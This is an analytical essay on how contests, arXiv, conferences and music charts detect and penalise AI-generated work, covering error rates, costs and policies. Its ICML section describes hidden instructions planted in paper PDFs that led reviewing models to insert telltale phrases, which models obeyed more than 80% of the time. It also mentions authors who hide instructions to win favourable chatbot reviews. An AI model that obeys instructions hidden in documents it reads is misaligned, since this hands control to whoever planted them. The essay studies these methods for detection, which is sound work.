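*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this reasoning to explain why criminal courts demand stronger proof than civil courts. The threshold is 90% if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and 50% if both mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil dispute.

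For a contest, the harm from a mistake depends on what happens after a flag. The harm ratios below are assumptions, which each gatekeeper should replace with its own. The last column gives the highest false positive rate at which an average flag would justify the action, if 2% of entries break the rule and the detector catches 90% of those.

| Action | Assumed *C*₁ to *C*₂ | Probability needed | Highest false positive rate |
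|---|---|---|---|
| Second reading | 1 to 20 | 5% | 37% |
| Desk rejection | 4 to 1 | 80% | 0.46% |
| Public disqualification | 99 to 1 | 99% | 0.02% |

A second reading does an honest writer almost no harm, so a flag from even a poor detector can justify one. With a false positive rate of 1%, a flag is 65% likely to be correct, which is not enough for a desk rejection. If 10% of entries broke the rule, a flag would be 91% likely to be correct, as the first table shows. That would be enough to reject a story quietly, but not to disqualify its author in public. To do that on a flag alone, the contest would need a false positive rate so low that it probably couldn't verify it, so it needs other evidence.

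A second reading, by a person, may not add much evidence. In the admissions study, officers rated essays on a scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". According to GPTZero, AI wrote about half of all the essays and 67.8% of those the officers suspected, so an officer's suspicion roughly doubled the odds that an essay was AI-written. If the contest's readers are equally good, a suspicious reader raises the probability after a flag from 65% to 79%, just short of the threshold for desk rejection. A reader who thinks a person wrote the story lowers it to 44%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the reader and the detector make unrelated mistakes, when both may react to the same stiff prose.

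The 65% is also an average over all flagged stories. A story that barely reached the detector's threshold is less likely to be AI-written than one with the highest possible score, so treating every flag alike puts writers with borderline stories at greater risk.

A deeper objection to deciding by probability alone is that it can be unjust. Philosophers illustrate this with a rodeo that 1,000 people watched but only 499 paid for. Any spectator picked at random probably didn't pay, yet it would seem wrong for the organisers to win a lawsuit against that person on this evidence. Likewise, if 56% of applicants to the master's programme used AI, a threshold of 50% would let the programme reject any of them without reading their application. Philosophers disagree about why this is unjust. One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that a decision should rest on all the evidence a conscientious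 investigation would produce. A gatekeeper following this proposal would ask for drafts or an explanation before calculating whether the probability is high enough.

### What the flags cost

Detector fees are low. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas put the fee for scanning a novel excerpt of about 970 words at $0.05 for Pangram, $0.09 for Originality.ai and $0.13 for GPTZero. If fees rise in proportion to length, screening 10,000 stories of 5,000 words each costs about $2,700 with Pangram and $6,700 with GPTZero. Jabarian and Imas also calculated that a correct flag costs two to six cents on average, but they counted only the fees for scanning AI passages. The contest has to scan all 10,000 stories to catch 180 rule-breakers, so it pays Pangram about $15 for each one it catches.

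Staff time costs much more. If checking a flag takes two hours, one in five flagged writers appeals, and an appeal takes five hours, each flag takes three hours on average. If staff time cost $40 an hour and 2% of entries broke the rule, the contest would pay the following, including Pangram's fees.

| False positive rate | Flags | Staff hours | Total cost | Cost per rule-breaker flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
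| 5% | 670 | 2,010 | $83,000 | $460 |
| 1% | 278 | 834 | $36,000 | $200 |
| 0.01% | 181 | 543 | $24,000 | $140 |

Under these assumptions, one extra percentage point of false positives costs about $11,800 in staff time. This is almost three times the difference between Pangram's and GPTZero's fees, so a contest that chooses a detector by price may lose money. The totals exclude the harm to honest writers whom the detector flags.

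Reading every entry costs more than screening, but a contest has to do most of that reading anyway. The Commonwealth prize receives close to 8,000 entries a year, and people read them at every stage, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize*. Reading 10,000 stories of 5,000 words once, at 250 words a minute, takes about 3,300 hours and costs about $133,000 at the same wage.

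Asking those readers to watch for AI adds little work, but it is a poor screen. Judging from their results, the admissions officers suspected about 72% of the AI-written essays and 34% of the human ones. At those rates, the contest's readers would suspect about 3,400 honest stories, and only 4% of their suspicions would be correct. Readers who know chatbots well should do much better, but the contest would have to find enough of them.

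Not enforcing the ban takes no staff time. The damage depends on how well AI-written work does, and the evidence on that is mixed. At the Hoshi award, 23% of entries involved AI, and three of the four winners in the general division had used it somewhere in the process. Four winners are too few to prove an advantage, and some of the AI use was trivial. The master's programme ran no detectors when it made the decisions in the study, yet applicants with AI-written essays did worse. After adjusting for other differences between applicants, the researchers estimated that each such essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points.

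A contest can avoid most of the expense by screening only the stories that might win. Scanning a shortlist of 25 would cost less than $7. If none of those stories were AI-written, a 1% false positive rate would give a 22% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. Screening only the shortlist doesn't help honest writers whom AI-written stories have already pushed off it. To protect some of them, the organisers could scan the best 200 stories before drawing up the shortlist, which would cost about $54 and produce about two false flags.

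## Looking for fake references, chatbot leftovers and planted phrases

Gatekeepers can avoid most of these calculations by ignoring style and looking for traces that a second person can check. arXiv now suspends authors for a year on such evidence. In 2026, ICML created the evidence itself by planting phrases in the papers it sent to reviewers.

### arXiv's one-year suspension

In mid-May 2026, Dietterich announced on X that arXiv would suspend authors for a year if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, were hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as one that supplies a 200-word summary and asks whether the author wants any changes.

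Dietterich told Nature that until recently arXiv had no standard penalty for misusing generative AI, and that it was publicising one to deter people. A few days later, arXiv's leadership confirmed to Ars Technica (2026) that the announcement was official policy.

Readers can file a complaint about a paper that got past arXiv's detection algorithm. According to The Next Web, a section chair has to confirm each suspension before it takes effect, and authors can appeal.

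Dietterich also announced that, after a suspension ended, arXiv would post an author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them first. Two months later, Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv sets this condition only in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically drops it after three such papers.

The suspension applies to every listed author. Ars Technica points out that this penalty is severe in fields such as astrophysics, where posting a preprint is a normal step in publishing and brings comments that help authors improve the paper. It could also hurt people listed without their permission. Sigurðsson says that arXiv holds co-authors jointly responsible only if they agreed to be listed, and that if someone added names without permission, it would generally report that person to their university. If one member of a collaboration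 of thousands posts an offending paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main penalty to the collaboration, though it may suspend that member too.

It is unclear how often arXiv has used the rule. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) reported in October that arXiv had suspended a batch of authors in May over hallucinated references, but did not say how many.

### Checking a reference list

To check for fake references, software can extract the reference list from a paper, split each entry into authors, title, journal, year and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), and search bibliographic databases for the entry. If it finds no close match, a person has to find out why.

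References are often flagged for innocent reasons. The software may have misread the PDF, the author may have misspelt the title, or the work may be an old book that no database lists. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, shows how much checking is left for people. It started with 464 suspicious references, and careful manual checks confirmed only 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers. Some of the other 434 may also have been invented, because the researchers counted only those they could prove. All 30 came from recent papers, which suggests that under this strict standard, earlier authors' ordinary sloppiness isn't mistaken for AI use.

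A fake reference can be hard to spot because parts of it are often real. One of the 30 gave the title and venue of an actual paper but none of its authors, instead listing prominent researchers in the field who had written nothing together that year. A Nature (2026) feature describes a citation that alarmed the researcher Guillaume Cabanac. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the citation named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Software that searched only for a similar title could have accepted either reference.

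Databases can also mislead the software. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), by Zhenyue Zhao, Paul Ginsparg and colleagues, reports that invented references now have their own entries in bibliographic systems. A checker that relies on such a system may find a record of a paper that nobody wrote. An honest author may find the same record and cite it. The citation would then prove that the author had not read the paper, but not that the author had used AI, so even a fake reference is not always incontrovertible evidence.

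Checking whether references exist will probably catch less as AI tools improve. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from AI research tools that retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. Such tools almost never invent a reference, but they copy small errors from the databases they search and cite real papers for claims that those papers don't support. Somebody has to read the cited paper to catch a misused citation.

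A leftover chatbot remark is easier to verify. Software can search for common phrases, and a reader can usually tell at once whether the author forgot to delete one or is quoting it in a paper about chatbots. The evidence is in the paper, so the author can see exactly what the accusation is.

### How common fake references are

In a study in The Lancet, Topaz and colleagues searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares recent studies, reports that the share of these papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

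Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in four collections of papers. They estimated that about 147,000 hallucinated citations appeared there in 2025.

| Collection | Estimated share of references that were hallucinated, 2025 |
|---|---|
| SSRN (mainly social science preprints) | 1.91% |
| arXiv | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |

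Both studies found that fake references are increasing, but their rates differ widely. The papers in the Lancet study had about 50 references each, so its 2025 rate is roughly one fake in 16,000 references. The estimate for PubMed Central is one in 370, which is more than 40 times as high. The papers they examined differed, but most of the gap probably comes from the methods. Topaz and colleagues counted individual references they identified as fabricated, a strict method that misses many fakes. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total, which may include references that are merely garbled.

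Peer review doesn't remove all fake references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper that three leading conferences on language processing published in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained a hallucinated reference, and half of these came from the most recent conference, even though the researchers who wrote and reviewed the papers study language models. The main American conference on computing education had 3 confirmed fake references in its 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026.

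arXiv's moderators don't routinely check reference lists. They nevertheless reject a disproportionate share of papers with fake references, presumably because such papers have other faults. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations still get through and appear on the site.

### The argument over arXiv's rule

The rule punishes carelessness rather than AI use. An author can have a model write a whole paper without risking a suspension, as long as they disclose this and check every line. Someone who writes every sentence personally but pastes in one reference from a chatbot without checking it does risk a suspension. This suits arXiv, which mainly needs to know whether it can rely on a paper. Dietterich argues that authors who don't check something as simple as a reference probably haven't checked the rest. The physics blog 4gravitons (2026) calls the rule a good idea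 for much the same reason.

Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, told Times Higher Education that science has many rules but few ways to enforce them. Abalkina expects the suspensions to fall mainly on paper mills, companies that sell authorship and citations. Sigurðsson had similar targets in mind, writing in a post quoted by the blog Economist Writing Every Day that the penalty was largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from "trying repeatedly" with papers that arXiv had rejected. Suspensions are well suited to repeat offenders, and Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, has informal evidence that a small number of people produce much of the slop. If Nosek is right, a few hundred suspensions could remove a lot of it.

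Some critics say suspension is too harsh for a first offence. Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, agrees in Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* that people should think less of authors who include AI-generated references, but compares the offence to speeding, which earns a ticket and not the death penalty. Users of X called Miller a fraud for this. The comparison exaggerates, since a suspended author can still publish in journals, but it fits some cases better than others. One bad reference in a list of 80 is weak evidence that the results are wrong, while a table of invented data that the author forgot to replace is very strong evidence. Dietterich's announcement set the same penalty for both. Sigurðsson's milder version at least lets arXiv treat them differently after the first year.

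Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule. Staff would have to judge every case and answer every appeal. If they pursue only a few cases, authors have little reason to start checking their references.

A rough calculation supports Richardson's doubts. If one submission in 277 had a fabricated reference, as in the Lancet study, arXiv would have received about 150 such papers in September 2026. In the computing education study, checkers examined about 33 suspicious references for each offending paper they confirmed. At that rate, if each reference took five minutes, confirming 150 papers would take more than 400 hours a month, before any appeals. Zhao and colleagues' estimate implies far more work, with around 7,000 fake references a month.

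arXiv had nearly 300 volunteer moderators in October, who were already handling about 1,000 papers a day. It is testing moderation tools built on LLMs, but Dietterich said they were far from ready for use. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the hard part is not finding tools but testing and installing them, because each stays useful for only a short time as models and users change.

Others think the rule aims at the wrong thing. Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI reviewing company, told Nature that suspended researchers will take their work elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason for arXiv to post it, and that platforms need to work together. Valeri Kremnev, who co-founded an AI start-up, supports the rule but asks why arXiv doesn't suspend people for slop in general. The likely reason is that a fake reference is easier to prove, since moderators who disagree about whether a paper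 is worthless will usually agree that a reference doesn't exist.

### How ICML planted its phrases

A peer review often has no reference list, and a reviewer may well delete the chatbot's remarks. The ICML organisers therefore arranged for AI-written reviews to contain something they could recognise. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, which is based on work by Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah.

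1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion.
3. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF that told any model to include both phrases in its review. People reading the PDF would not normally see it.
4. They checked the reviews of each paper for its phrases.
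5. A person inspected every hit, to make sure that the reviewer wasn't simply reporting the hidden instruction.

The organisers penalised only reviewers under Policy A, who had agreed not to use LLMs, and used no general AI detectors. The method found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, and the organisers deleted those reviews. Fifty-one reviewers had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews, so the organisers deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool.

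At ICML, a submission can have a designated reciprocal reviewer, who reviews other people's papers in return. Of the 506 offenders, 398 had this role for at least one active submission. The organisers also desk-rejected those submissions, which came to 497 papers, about 2% of the total.

### Why ICML could calculate its error rate

The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review, across all those written by Policy A reviewers, at 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. ICML received roughly 80,000 reviews in total. If all of them were honest, a detector with the same error rate for each review would wrongly flag about eight.

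A simplified calculation shows how the chance can be so small. Let *N* be the number of phrases in the dictionary and *k* the number of them that an honest review happens to contain. The chance that both of the phrases drawn for the paper are among those *k* is

*p* = *k*(*k* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

If an honest review contains six phrases from the dictionary, the chance *p* of wrongly flagging it is about one in a billion. Among 80,000 such reviews, the chance of at least one wrong flag is at most 80,000 × *p*, or about 0.00008. This is close to the organisers' figure, though they may have calculated theirs differently.

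The calculation works because the organisers drew the phrases at random. They know the exact odds of the draw, and an honest reviewer's choice of words can't depend on a draw the reviewer knows nothing about. Non-native speakers and people with a stiff, formal style are therefore no more likely than anyone else to be wrongly flagged. Developers of a style detector can only measure how often it errs on a sample of human writing and hope that the next writers resemble the sample.

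Planted phrases are also reliable when few reviewers break the rule. At ICML, the expected number of coincidental matches was close to zero, so nearly every flag would have been correct even if only ten reviewers had broken it. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest reviews would have flagged about 800 of them if ICML had run it on every review, as many as the planted phrases caught.

The 0.0001 figure accounts only for coincidence, not for mistakes in the human check. Those should be rare, because the inspector only has to see whether the reviewer was discussing the hidden instruction. The phrases also don't show how much of a review the model wrote. Agarwal and colleagues claim only that the reviewer used an LLM at some point while composing the review, and they don't judge the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions. That was enough to establish a violation under Policy A,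 but under Policy B, which allowed some uses, the same two phrases would not have shown whether the reviewer had broken a rule.

### Why the true number is higher

The 795 reviews are a minimum. The method mainly catches reviewers who give the PDF to a model and copy its answer, which the organisers describe as some of the most egregious and careless uses. In their tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If models followed it 80% of the time during the review period, the 795 detected would imply about 990 such reviews. That estimate leaves out reviewers who used a model in other ways. People were also discussing the hidden instructions publicly for almost the whole review period, so some reviewers had a warning.

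The 1% understates the problem for another reason. It is a share of all ICML reviews, including those under Policy B, but only reviews under Policy A could count as violations. If half of the reviews fell under Policy A, for example, at least 2% of those would have broken the rule. The reviewers who broke it had all either asked for Policy A or said they would accept it.

### Objections to planted phrases

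Many reviewers dislike being deceived. NeurIPS forbade reviewers to upload papers to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality, and later in 2026 it used hidden instructions to enforce the rule. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who wrote that "designing a trap that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship" of trust between reviewers and organisers. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called the instructions a "poor mechanism" and thinks people blame reviewers too much for the wider problems of peer review.

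Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it, more than for almost anything else in years of work on peer review. "People were really tired of reviewers copy-pasting AI-generated reviews", Shah said. Shah is not a neutral judge, and nobody seems to have surveyed the reviewers. But the charge of presuming bad faith is weaker at ICML than it sounds, because honest reviewers lost nothing from the hidden text, and authors who had asked for AI-free reviews had a right to expect that somebody would check.

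Hidden text can also harm authors. Some authors have hidden instructions in their own papers to get favourable reviews from chatbots, so a reviewer who notices such text may suspect them of cheating. Auer recommended rejecting a NeurIPS paper for this reason, then withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper and reading about it on Reddit. Auer fears that other reviewers never learned where the text came from. The NeurIPS committee said it was replying to every reviewer who noticed the text and telling them not to penalise the paper, but that doesn't protect authors whose reviewer never asks about it. The committee would not discuss the instructions in detail because that would make them less effective.

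NeurIPS may also lack ICML's main safeguard, a random draw of phrases for each paper. The Transmitter reports that one of NeurIPS's telltale phrases was "The claims of the paper", which plenty of honest reviewers might write. Atito found the same instruction in all four papers under review and in the organisers' copy of Atito's own paper. If NeurIPS used the same few ordinary phrases throughout, ICML's figure of 0.0001 does not apply to an accused NeurIPS reviewer.

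The harm to co-authors is harder to defend. When ICML rejected a paper because of its reciprocal reviewer, the reviewer's co-authors lost their paper too. Co-authors penalised by arXiv had at least put their names to the paper with the fake reference, whereas ICML's had no part in the offending review and, since reviews are confidential, could not properly have checked it. The organisers' main defence is that the reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use LLMs, which justifies penalising the reviewers but not their co-authors. The practical case for the penalty is that reviewers are unpaid and lose little when a review is deleted, but they and their colleagues will try to avoid losing a paper. A conference that relies on this argument should therefore tell all authors when they submit that their paper can be rejected for one person's conduct as a reviewer.

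The penalties also disrupted the review of other papers. Authors who had done nothing wrong lost reviews, and the area chairs, who oversee reviewing for a group of papers, had to look for replacements at short notice. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, and that work was wasted. Based on ICML's percentages, each paper had about three reviews, so as many as 1,500 could have been wasted, nearly twice the number the method caught. The organisers warned that reviewers whose papers they had rejected might also stop responding. They said they regretted the disruption and had offered support to the affected chairs. Some flagged reviewers wrote to the organisers to admit the violation and accept responsibility.

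## Checking music, pictures and broadcasts

Songs and pictures have no reference lists to check, so gatekeepers need other evidence. They can look for traces that a generator leaves in the file, or ask for material that only the maker should have, such as the separate tracks of a recording. But broadcasters and music charts mostly rely on what their suppliers tell them.

### What broadcasters bar

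In late 2025, iHeartMedia, which owns hundreds of American radio stations, began calling its programmes "Guaranteed Human". RadioInsight's *iHeart Launches Anti-AI Guaranteed Human Campaign* reproduces the memo announcing this to staff. The company promised not to use AI-generated presenters or play AI music with "synthetic vocalists pretending to be human", and the pledge also covers the podcasts it publishes. It still uses AI behind the scenes. According to Radio Ink's *iHeart CCO Crunches the Numbers Behind 'Guaranteed Human'*, the pledge grew out of a company survey in which 90% of consumers said they wanted their media to come from a real human, although 70% already used AI themselves.

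iHeart's promise about music is narrower than its slogan. Read literally, it allows AI instrumentals, and it allows a synthetic singer if the station introduces the singer as synthetic. It is also harder to keep than the promise about presenters, because iHeart hires its presenters and knows they are real people, but gets its songs from record companies.

The BBC adopted a looser rule in July 2026. Clarke explains in *The BBC's Policy on the use of AI in Music* that musicians may use AI to support their work but not to replace a person's part in developing the creative idea. A track made by "simply prompting, generating, selecting, or lightly modifying AI outputs" is unlikely to qualify. Artists and partners who submit music must now state whether and how they used AI, and the BBC promises to tell listeners. Producers weigh the answer alongside their own judgement of the track. The policy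 mentions no detector and no penalty for a false answer. A radio station has little need for either, because a producer who has doubts about a track can play a different one.

The BBC asks outside companies about AI earlier, when it commissions a programme. Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance* describes a new box on the commissioning form for any proposed use of generative AI, and IBC adds that producers should discuss any use that might need disclosing with their commissioner. Asking early avoids much of the fear that keeps journal authors silent, since they risk losing months of work if they admit to using AI in a finished paper. A producer who proposes an AI face swap to hide a witness's identity would only have to discuss it with the commissioner.

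### The charts

A music chart is supposed to show what people listened to, so its compilers need a rule for leaving out a hit. They can't drop a song just because something about it seems wrong, as a producer can.

In January 2026, a song called "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine"), by an artist named Jacub, reached number one on Spotify's Swedish chart. Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden's Official Charts* reports that IFPI Sweden, the record industry body that compiles the country's official chart, excluded it. The journalist Emanuel Karlsten, not a detector, exposed the song by finding out who was behind it. According to Mixmag's *Sweden's biggest track of 2026 so far banned from charts* (2026), Jacub was a team of producers connected to a Danish company, Stellar Music, and two of them reportedly worked in its AI department.

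The producers did not deny using AI, so the song's eligibility depended on whether it was mainly AI-generated. TechRepublic's *Bandcamp and Sweden Hit Back Against AI-Generated Music* recounts their defence that they had not merely "pressed a button" and that AI had been a supporting tool in a process that people guided. IFPI Sweden ruled that the song was mainly AI-generated, which was enough to exclude it. Karlsten's discovery was a good reason to question the song, but the names on a registration don't show how much of a song a model made.

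The industry has since tried to define such words. IFPI (2026), the international federation of record companies, announced principles for official charts worldwide on 30 July. The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) applied them a month later and worked out the details. Under ARIA's definitions, a recording is AI-generated if AI produced all or the primary portion of its creative elements. It is AI-assisted if people substantially created it, sang the lead vocal and played the main instruments. Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia's official charts* gives examples from ARIA's FAQ.

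| What AI did | Eligible for the Australian charts? |
|---|---|
| Generated the whole song from a prompt | No |
| Generated the lead vocal | No |
| Generated a key instrumental part | No |
| Generated backing vocals under a human lead | Yes |
| Supplied a drum machine, or instrument sounds that a person played | Yes |
| Mastered the recording or separated it into parts | Yes |

The table sorts uses by the part AI plays in the song, which people can agree on more easily than a percentage. It also settles some real cases. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*, notes that the rule came during the long run of a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with vocals and drums that an Australian producer generated with AI. The table might allow the drums, but it excludes the song because the lead vocal is AI-generated.

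Other cases remain open. Suppose a producer sings a melody and has a model convert the recording into a stranger's voice. The phrasing and timing are the producer's, but every sound the listener hears comes from the model. Whether AI "generated" that performance depends on whether "performance" means the phrasing and timing or the sound. A song that a chatbot composed and a human band recorded is also hard to classify, because the examples of forbidden use are about performance and the recording would contain no synthetic sound.

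Under its Code of Practice, ARIA (2026) can exclude a recording if it "reasonably considers" that people did not substantially create it, so it does not need proof. Suppliers must act honestly, take reasonable care that their information is accurate and answer requests promptly, including audit requests. Refusing to help check a track or failing to follow an industry labelling standard is also a ground for exclusion. ARIA can remove a recording from past and future charts, withdraw its gold or platinum status and ask for a number-one award back. Artists can contest an exclusion with evidence, first before a chart committee and then before ARIA's board.

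ARIA relies on suppliers to declare whether each release is AI-generated, and questions them only if someone raises a credible concern, according to *ARIA Starts Excluding AI-Generated Tracks on 31 August* (2026), a post by the music distributor Interspace Music. Independent musicians usually release music through a distributor, whose form may fill in the answer by default. As with the publishers who enter stories for the Caine Prize, the person making the declaration may not know how the work was made. A wrong answer can have serious consequences, because a version re-recorded with human performers counts as a new recording and loses the old one's chart history.

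### Bans and labels on music platforms

Bandcamp, a website where musicians sell directly to fans, banned music generated "wholly or in substantial part by AI" in January 2026, according to Rolling Stone UK's *Bandcamp bans any music made with AI*. Bandcamp asked users to report suspicious tracks and, according to Blunt Magazine, reserved the right to remove music "on suspicion of being AI generated", which is a low bar for removing work that a musician sells for a living.

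Listeners' suspicions are a poor guide to whether music is AI-generated. The law firm CMS saw Bandcamp's reliance on manual reports as a weakness, citing a study in which 97% of participants could not tell which tracks were wholly AI-generated. This appears to be the 2025 survey commissioned by the French streaming service Deezer, in which participants heard two AI songs and one human song. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, people who tossed a coin for each song would have passed 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of participants did, probably because they tended to mistake AI songs for human ones.

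Bandcamp now also uses a detector from SubmitHub, a website musicians use to send songs to playlist curators and blogs, according to MusicRadar's *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI*. The detector scanned more than a million tracks released in July 2026 and classified 23.2% as fully AI-generated and another 15.3% as containing AI audio that people had modified. Yet 31% of artists whose releases it flagged this year insist that they used no AI.

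Either the detector makes many mistakes or many artists are lying or mistaken. If 31% of July's flags were wrong, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 12% of all the tracks, or one in six of the human ones. That is hard to reconcile with SubmitHub's claimed accuracy of 99.4%, unless the detector does much worse on new releases than on the music in its tests. Some artists may not know that a hired producer or a bought sample introduced AI into their track. SubmitHub blocks any track that its detector rates at least 85% likely to be AI, and admits that it may block some wrongly. Curators had accepted 16% of such tracks, compared with 31% of the others, so the policy also spares musicians from paying for submissions that would probably fail.

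Deezer labels AI music instead of banning it. Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* reports that Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day when it introduced its detector in January 2025. In April 2026 the figure was almost 75,000, or 44% of uploads, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). Deezer's later *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of uploads on peak days. Deezer keeps these tracks available but tags the albums and excludes the tracks from its playlists and recommendations. By August 2026 it had done this with more than 42 million tracks.

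When about half of submitted tracks are AI-generated, almost every flag from a decent detector is correct, but the number of wrong flags can still be large. Deezer's April figures imply about 95,000 human-made tracks a day, so a false positive rate of 1% would mean 950 wrong tags daily. With that many errors, a tag that reduces a musician's recommendations is easier to justify than a deletion or a public accusation.

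Deezer also has data on how people listen, which no contest judge has. Fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of its streams, and it found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically played by automated accounts to collect royalties. Deezer withholds payment for fraudulent streams whether or not the track is AI-generated. ARIA's code likewise lets it exclude manipulated streams without establishing who made the music. But fraud checks would not have stopped Jacub, because Jacub had real fans.

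Labels and bans both have public support. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, Deezer (2026) found that 80% wanted labels on AI music and 60% wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of the major charts. Deezer has a financial interest because it sells its detector, which Billboard uses to identify AI songs on its American charts.

### How audio detectors work

Detectors have more evidence to work with in audio than in text, where they have only the author's choice of words, because a sound file contains many details that nobody hears. Music generators typically produce a compressed numerical code, which a component called a decoder turns into sound. Decoding leaves faint patterns, such as small peaks at particular frequencies. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) cites research that traces these peaks to the decoder's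 design.

A simple detector turns a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and cuts it into windows of a few seconds. Developers train an image-recognition network on these windows much as they would train a text classifier. In principle, a predictable tune or a singer's accent should not affect the result, so this kind of detector should avoid the bias that early text detectors showed against people writing in a second language.

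AI-music detectors have other weaknesses. For *What AI-Music Detectors Actually Detect*, Bordovský built a detector and trained it on about 13,500 tracks, including the output of twelve AI generators. It correctly classified about 96% of new tracks from generators it had been trained on. But it rated music from Lyria, a Google generator missing from the training data, as "100% human". It also failed on version 4 of Suno, a popular song generator, although the training data included earlier and later versions.

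Bordovský then took a real recording and passed it through Encodec, a program that compresses sound with a neural network and then decodes it. No AI had composed or performed anything, but the detector gave the result a 97.7% probability of being AI. The detector was recognising the decoder. This is one track in one experiment, but it explains why the detector misses AI music from an unfamiliar decoder and flags human music that has gone through a familiar one. A musician who cleans up an old recording with an AI tool may therefore trigger a flag without breaking ARIA's rule.

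Ordinary edits such as compression, equalisation and changes of pitch or speed alter a recording's spectrum, and *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio* warns that a detector can mistake these alterations for signs of AI.

### Error rates for music

*ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) compared four publicly available detectors on the same songs. Oh first used a separate set of tracks to set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of human music. The table covers the 562 tracks that all four detectors could process.

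| Detector | AI tracks caught | Human tracks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ArtifactNet | 86.5% | 2.9% |
| Deezer's public research code | 62.4% | 7.2% |
| SpecTTTra | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| CLAM | 0% | 0% |

CLAM caught nothing because it gave so many human tracks the highest possible score that no usable threshold met the 5% limit. At its default setting, it caught 89% of the AI tracks but also flagged 94% of the human ones. Oh appears to have developed ArtifactNet, so someone else needs to confirm its lead. Deezer also runs a different detector on its own service from the one in the research code, and that detector may be much better.

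These averages combine very different results from different sources. Deezer's research code caught 97% of one collection of Suno songs but only 33% of a collection from nine other generators. It wrongly flagged 2% of the human tracks from a well-known free music archive and 21% of those Oh gathered elsewhere on the web. Judging by Oh's percentages, the second group contained only 38 tracks, eight of them wrongly flagged, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 35%. Even so, a music chart that had tested the detector only on the archive would have badly underestimated how often it wrongly flags human music.

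ArtifactNet also returned no result for 17 of the 579 tracks in the full test. When Oh counted these as errors, the detection rate stayed the same and the false positive rate rose from 2.9% to 13.5%, so all 17 were human-made. A gatekeeper that treated a missing result as suspicious would have burdened the musicians who made these tracks without catching any more AI-generated music.

AI-generated music is much harder to detect in broadcasts, because music on television is often short, quiet and covered by speech. López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring*, collected 40 hours of clips from real television, half with AI-generated music and half with human music. They compared a detector trained on clean songs with one trained on songs mixed with speech. The F1 scores below combine the detection rate with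 the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Material | Trained on clean songs | Trained on songs mixed with speech |
|---|---|---|
| Clean songs | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Simulated television | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Real television | 0.19 | 0.47 |

For the real clips, López-Ayala and colleagues had included an AI song only if five detectors all identified its clean version as AI, so the collapse came from the broadcast conditions. The recordings were also low quality, as is usual in archives that monitor thousands of channels. A broadcaster can avoid most of these problems by scanning a supplier's file before anyone mixes it into a programme, but a rights organisation looking for AI music in other people's broadcasts doesn't have that option.

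### Songs that are partly AI

All these tests compare fully generated music with human music, but the harder disputes concern songs that mix the two. Suppose a band plays every instrument and adds a synthetic singer. A detector that averages over the whole track may miss the voice, while one that reports any AI sound can't distinguish a forbidden lead vocal from permitted backing vocals. Oh says the test doesn't show whether a partly AI-assisted production should be called synthetic.

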